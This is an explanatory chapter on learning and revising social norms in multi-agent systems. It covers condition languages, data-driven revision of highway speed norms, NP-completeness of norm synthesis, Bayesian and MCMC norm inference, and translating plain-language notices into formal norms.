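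## Conditions learned from behaviour or stated in ordinary language

The author of a norm can state its conditions in ordinary language, or have a program infer them from agents' behaviour, instead of writing them as formulas. The conditions a program can infer and the amount of data it needs depend on the language it uses to express them.

### How the condition language limits learning

Suppose a newcomer to the warehouse considers only norms whose two conditions are conjunctions of literals (atoms or negated atoms). Each of the four atoms can appear unnegated, appear negated or be absent, so there are 3⁴ = 81 conjunctions, including the empty one, ⊤. Counting both obligations and prohibitions, there are 2 × 81 × 81 = 13,122 norms. If the conditions can be arbitrary formulas, there are 65,536 distinct conditions and about 8.6 billion norms.

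| Conditions | Candidate norms | Distinct sets of violating states |
|---|---|---|
| conjunctions of literals | 13,122 | 410 |
| arbitrary formulas | 8,589,934,592 | 65,536 |

The last column is much smaller because many norms, such as an obligation to be slow and a prohibition on being ¬slow, have the same violations. A learner that only has to predict violations can treat such equivalent norms as one.

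The smaller language cannot express some norms. Suppose robots must move slowly when they are beside a person in the aisle, and also whenever they carry a load. The context condition is (aisle ∧ person) ∨ carry, and no single norm built from conjunctions has the same violations. The learner could still find two norms that together cover the rule, if it searches for sets of norms.

The larger language needs more data. Suppose a supervisor tells the learner which states are violations. If any set of states is possible, the label on one state reveals nothing about the others, so the learner needs all sixteen labels, or 1,048,576 with twenty atoms. A learner that assumes a single conjunction describes the violations can identify aisle ∧ person ∧ ¬slow from five:

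- {aisle, person} and {aisle, person, carry} are violations, so carry is irrelevant.
- {person}, {aisle} and {aisle, person, slow} are lawful, so aisle, person and ¬slow all matter.

Five labels are still enough with twenty atoms if the two violations differ in every irrelevant atom. But if the assumption is false, the learner may produce a wrong norm that fits those labels.

### Revising a norm from recorded behaviour

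A designer may have records of good and bad outcomes without knowing which norm would separate them. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) uses such records to revise a norm that works badly. The objective may be something a norm cannot require directly. For example, a driver does not fully control whether a collision happens, so the designer has to regulate something else, such as speed.

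The norms are prohibitions with deadlines. For example, (km2 ∧ car, sp70, km7) forbids cars to exceed 70 km/h from the second kilometre of a highway until the seventh. The prohibition ends as soon as the deadline arrives, whereas the 2021 definition covered an extra state.

The method has four steps:

1. A monitor records a trace of each vehicle's journey.
2. A separate evaluator, human or automated, labels each trace good or bad. The revision program sees the labels but not the reasons for them.
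3. The program generates candidate revisions, using atoms from the recorded states.
4. It chooses the most accurate candidate. A norm classifies a trace correctly if the trace is bad and violates the norm, or is good and complies with it.

The program weakens or strengthens a norm by adding to its formulas.

| Part | To weaken the prohibition | To strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | add a conjunct with ∧ | add an alternative with ∨ |
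| Prohibited state | add a conjunct with ∧ | add an alternative with ∨ |
| Deadline | add an alternative with ∨ | add a conjunct with ∧ |

Changing sp70 to sp70 ∧ sp80, for example, raises the speed limit to 80 km/h, because only vehicles above that speed satisfy both atoms. Changing the deadline to km7 ∨ km5 ends the norm two kilometres earlier. A third type of revision, alteration, can weaken some parts of a norm and strengthen others.

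#### The highway experiments

Dell'Anna and colleagues tested the method on a simulated ten-kilometre highway with cars and trucks. A quarter of the drivers ignored the norms. The evaluator labelled a journey good if the vehicle's CO₂ emissions stayed below 100 grams per second and the journey took less than 450 seconds. Each of 100 simulations began with a randomly chosen speed norm and recorded 1,500 journeys.

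| Norm | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| original | 54% |
| after weakening | 56% |
| after strengthening | 75% |
| after alteration | 78% |

Strengthening helped more than weakening because the original norms were mostly too lenient. About 48% of journeys were bad, but only 7% violated the norm in force. The selection step was needed because picking a candidate alteration at random gave only 51% accuracy on average.

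The improvement was less uniform than the averages suggest. Half the altered norms gained ten percentage points or less, and about a quarter gained nothing. A few gained far more, up to 88 points. A gain that large is possible only if the original norm had misclassified nearly every journey.

The revised norms also depended heavily on the conditions under which the monitor had collected the data. When the program revised a norm using three-quarters of the journeys from a simulation, the revised norm was 78% accurate on the remaining quarter. On new journeys with no norm in force, accuracy rose only from 50% to 59%.

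This dependence can lead to a revision in the wrong direction. Suppose a very low speed limit causes a traffic jam. Every driver complies, and every journey is labelled bad because it takes too long. The data contain only lawful journeys with bad labels, so the program can only make the norm stricter, although the designer should raise the limit. Dell'Anna and colleagues therefore suggest collecting data under several different norms, or under none.

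More data would not remove every error. CO₂ emissions depend on acceleration as well as speed, so a norm about speed alone may not be enough to distinguish good journeys from bad ones.

#### Revising two norms together

In a further experiment, the program revised a speed norm and a safety-distance norm, either separately or together. When accuracy is measured for the pair, a bad journey counts as fully correct only if it violates both norms. By this measure, revising the norms together raised accuracy from 47% to 68%. It also classified more journeys correctly under both norms than revising them separately did.

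However, a single violation makes a journey unlawful. If a pair of norms counts as correct when a good journey violates neither norm or a bad journey violates at least one, the published averages give a different ranking, with the original pairs classifying 51% of journeys correctly, the jointly revised pairs 74% and the separately revised pairs 80%. Separate revision therefore worked better here for a designer who wants a rulebook that catches bad journeys.

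### The difficulty of finding an exact norm

The revision program searches for a better norm rather than a perfect one. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022) prove in *The Complexity of Norm Synthesis and Revision* that deciding whether a perfect norm exists is NP-complete, for both prohibitions and obligations with deadlines.

The proof for prohibitions translates a standard NP-complete problem, 3SAT, into traces. An instance of 3SAT is a list of clauses such as x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃, and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. The translation works as follows:

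1. A state s triggers the norm, and a state t is prohibited.
2. Each variable xᵢ has two further states, uᵢ and vᵢ. If uᵢ satisfies the deadline, xᵢ is true. If vᵢ does, xᵢ is false.
3. The clause x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ becomes the trace s → u₁ → u₂ → v₃ → t, with the label "good".

This trace triggers the norm and later reaches the prohibited state, so it can comply only if the norm expires in between. At least one of the three middle states must therefore satisfy the deadline, just as at least one literal in the clause must be true. Other traces ensure that exactly one of uᵢ and vᵢ satisfies the deadline. A fast method for finding exact norms would thus also solve 3SAT quickly.

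It is also NP-complete to find a set of norms such that every bad trace violates at least one norm and no good trace violates any. If such a set exists, there is one with no more norms than there are bad traces, because we can keep one violated norm for each bad trace and remove the rest without making a good trace unlawful. However, a set that needs a separate norm for each bad trace would probably predict new bad traces poorly.

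A designer may also want to change an accepted norm as little as possible. Deciding whether an exact norm exists within a given distance of the old one is again NP-complete, if the distance is quick to compute. The revision method runs in polynomial time because it considers only a limited number of conjunctions, at most 1,024 at a time in the highway experiments, so it can miss the best norm even when the language can express it.

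Even an exact norm may not be the right one. Dell'Anna and colleagues describe a steep street where trucks sometimes crash into a barrier. They give five traces, two of them bad, and a norm that fits, then mention two alternatives. In words, the three norms are:

- Once a truck is on the street, being a fast truck on the street is forbidden until the vehicle leaves.
- Once a truck is on the street, being fast is forbidden until the vehicle leaves.
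- Being a fast truck on the street is always forbidden.

All three norms classify the five traces correctly. But a truck that drives down slowly and is fast in its first state after leaving violates only the second norm, because in this paper a prohibition still covers the state in which its deadline arrives. The designer has to decide whether that was intended, since the five traces do not settle it.

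### Degrees of belief in candidate norms

A learner can give each candidate norm a degree of belief instead of choosing one that fits the data. Cranefield and colleagues do this for agents that move between places on a graph. Their candidates oblige or forbid an agent to visit a place at some time, immediately after another place, or at some time after another place. The context is therefore at most one place, which keeps the list of candidates finite.

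For each candidate, the learner tracks the odds that the norm exists, compared with there being no norms. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for updating them:

new odds = old odds × p(observation | norm) / p(observation | no norms)

To calculate these probabilities, the learner assumes that compliant agents choose at random among the plans that obey the norm, while other agents choose among all plans that reach their goal. It also needs an estimate of how many agents comply.

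Suppose delivery robots can either cross the aisle or take a detour, and 90% of robots comply with norms. The candidate norm is a ban on crossing.

- Without norms, each plan has probability 0.5.
- With the ban, a robot takes the detour with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 and crosses with probability 0.05.
- Each detour therefore multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, and each crossing multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1.

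Nine detours and one crossing multiply the odds in favour of the ban by 1.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 32. If the odds started at 0.5, as in the published experiments, they are now about 16 to 1. The plan-recognition algorithm, as printed, discarded the ban on the same evidence.

#### Evidence from sanctions

The learner can also learn from sanctions, even though it does not know which norm a sanction is for. In the experiments, 99% of violations were observed and agents sanctioned 99% of those, while 1% of moves were punished for reasons unrelated to any norm. With these figures, a sanction just after a robot crosses the aisle multiplies the odds that crossing is banned by about 98. The crossing itself multiplies those odds by 0.1, so the two together still favour the ban. An unpunished crossing is strong evidence against it.

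Real sanctions often follow violations less reliably. If only 3% of violations were sanctioned, a sanction would multiply the odds that the ban exists by about 4 instead of 98, and a crossing followed by a sanction would, overall, be slight evidence that there is no ban.

Cranefield and colleagues varied how often the observed agents ignored the norms. A newcomer agent watched 20 journeys, with sanctions, and then followed the candidate norms with the highest odds. It usually followed 18 candidates, in a scenario with seven real norms.

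| Chance that an agent ignored the norms | Newcomer's plans that were lawful (precision) | Lawful plans it would still use (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% | 96% |
| 30% | 67% | 85% |
| 60% | 62% | 81% |
| 100% | 57% | 74% |

The method works well even when violations are frequent, while learners that assume near-universal compliance fail. But even in the most law-abiding society, about a third of the newcomer's plans broke a real norm. That rate may be acceptable for customs about routes, but hardly for a robot learning when to slow down near people.

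#### Searching without a complete list

Cranefield and colleagues had to list every candidate in advance. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (2021) instead defines the candidates with a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for building expressions that assigns a probability to each choice made along the way. Conditions can be nested to any depth, so the grammar can generate infinitely many norms.

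The program starts with a random norm and repeatedly replaces a randomly chosen part of it. It accepts or rejects each change based on how well the new norm explains the observations and how probable that norm is under the grammar. Over many steps, the program visits more probable norms more often. This search method is called Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC).

The grammar makes the trade-off between a small language and a large one less severe. It allows long norms, but each added part lowers a norm's prior probability, so the learner needs stronger evidence to accept it. This preference for shorter norms also removes useless exceptions. For example, if an obligation does not apply to green triangles, adding a permission to put green triangles in zone 1 makes the norm less probable without changing its predictions.

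In the test, a simulated robot arm moved coloured blocks between three zones, and the program identified the true norm. The observer knew, or had already estimated, how often the robot broke it.

#### Learning several norms at once

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) places a learner among three experienced agents who gather apples and clean a river. The agents follow five norms, and the learner considers 68 candidates. After 300 steps, it had accepted 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. This implies that it accepted about thirteen norms, roughly nine of which the other agents did not follow.

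Some of the false norms came from regularities in the environment. The agents cleaned the river so often that nobody moved while it was more than 55% polluted, and the learner concluded that moving then was forbidden. Others, such as rules with slightly different pollution thresholds, overlapped with real norms. The learner updates each candidate as if it were the only norm, so it does not lower the credibility of near-duplicates when a real norm already explains the behaviour.

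The learner also made the opposite mistake. Farmers had to pay the cleaners in apples, but they had difficulty catching a cleaner to hand them over. The learner often treated the failed attempts as evidence that the duty did not exist, and its average confidence in the duty was only 0.4 after 300 steps.

These mistakes can spread when learners learn from each other. In a population where new agents replaced old ones, a ban on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Duties were harder to pass on because they applied only to particular roles, and the population lost them even when agents lived for 600 steps. When no agent began with norms, the agents still converged on some, many of which served no purpose.

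### Norms in ordinary language

An operator could avoid most of this guesswork by posting a notice, such as "Slow down near people". Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a large language model could either judge directly whether behaviour complies with such a notice or translate the notice into a formal specification for other programs. They do not test either method.

Direct judgement needs no fixed list of atoms. The notice covers a visitor in a wheelchair or a technician on a ladder, even if nobody defined an atom for either. A model may also account for exceptions that the operator would otherwise have to write as formulas, for example that a robot clearing an escape route during a fire should not slow down for everyone it meets.

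However, the notice has no exact violation test. "Near" could mean one metre or five, and a model's classification of the same conduct may change if the operator rewords the notice as "Take care around people". If the robot and the monitor use different models, the robot can be fined for conduct that its own model classified as compliant. A program also cannot prove that two notices never conflict, as it can for two tuples over a fixed set of states.

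Translation restores the exact test, but the translation can be wrong. "Robots must be slow in the aisle when people are about" could become either of these norms:

- ⟨O, aisle ∧ person, slow⟩
- ⟨O, aisle, slow⟩, if the operator meant whenever people are at work in the building

Two translations can look different and have the same violations, so it helps to compare the states that violate each one. Here the second norm is violated in two more states, {aisle} and {aisle, carry}, so the operator only has to say whether a robot may drive fast in an empty aisle.

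If nobody is available to answer, the learner can combine the text with observation. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest using a language model to supply the initial probabilities of the candidate norms. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to the two translations, 90% of robots comply, and robots choose between fast and slow at random when both are allowed. A robot then drives fast through an empty aisle with probability 0.5 under the first norm and 0.05 under the second, so seeing this once makes the first norm ten times as likely as the second.
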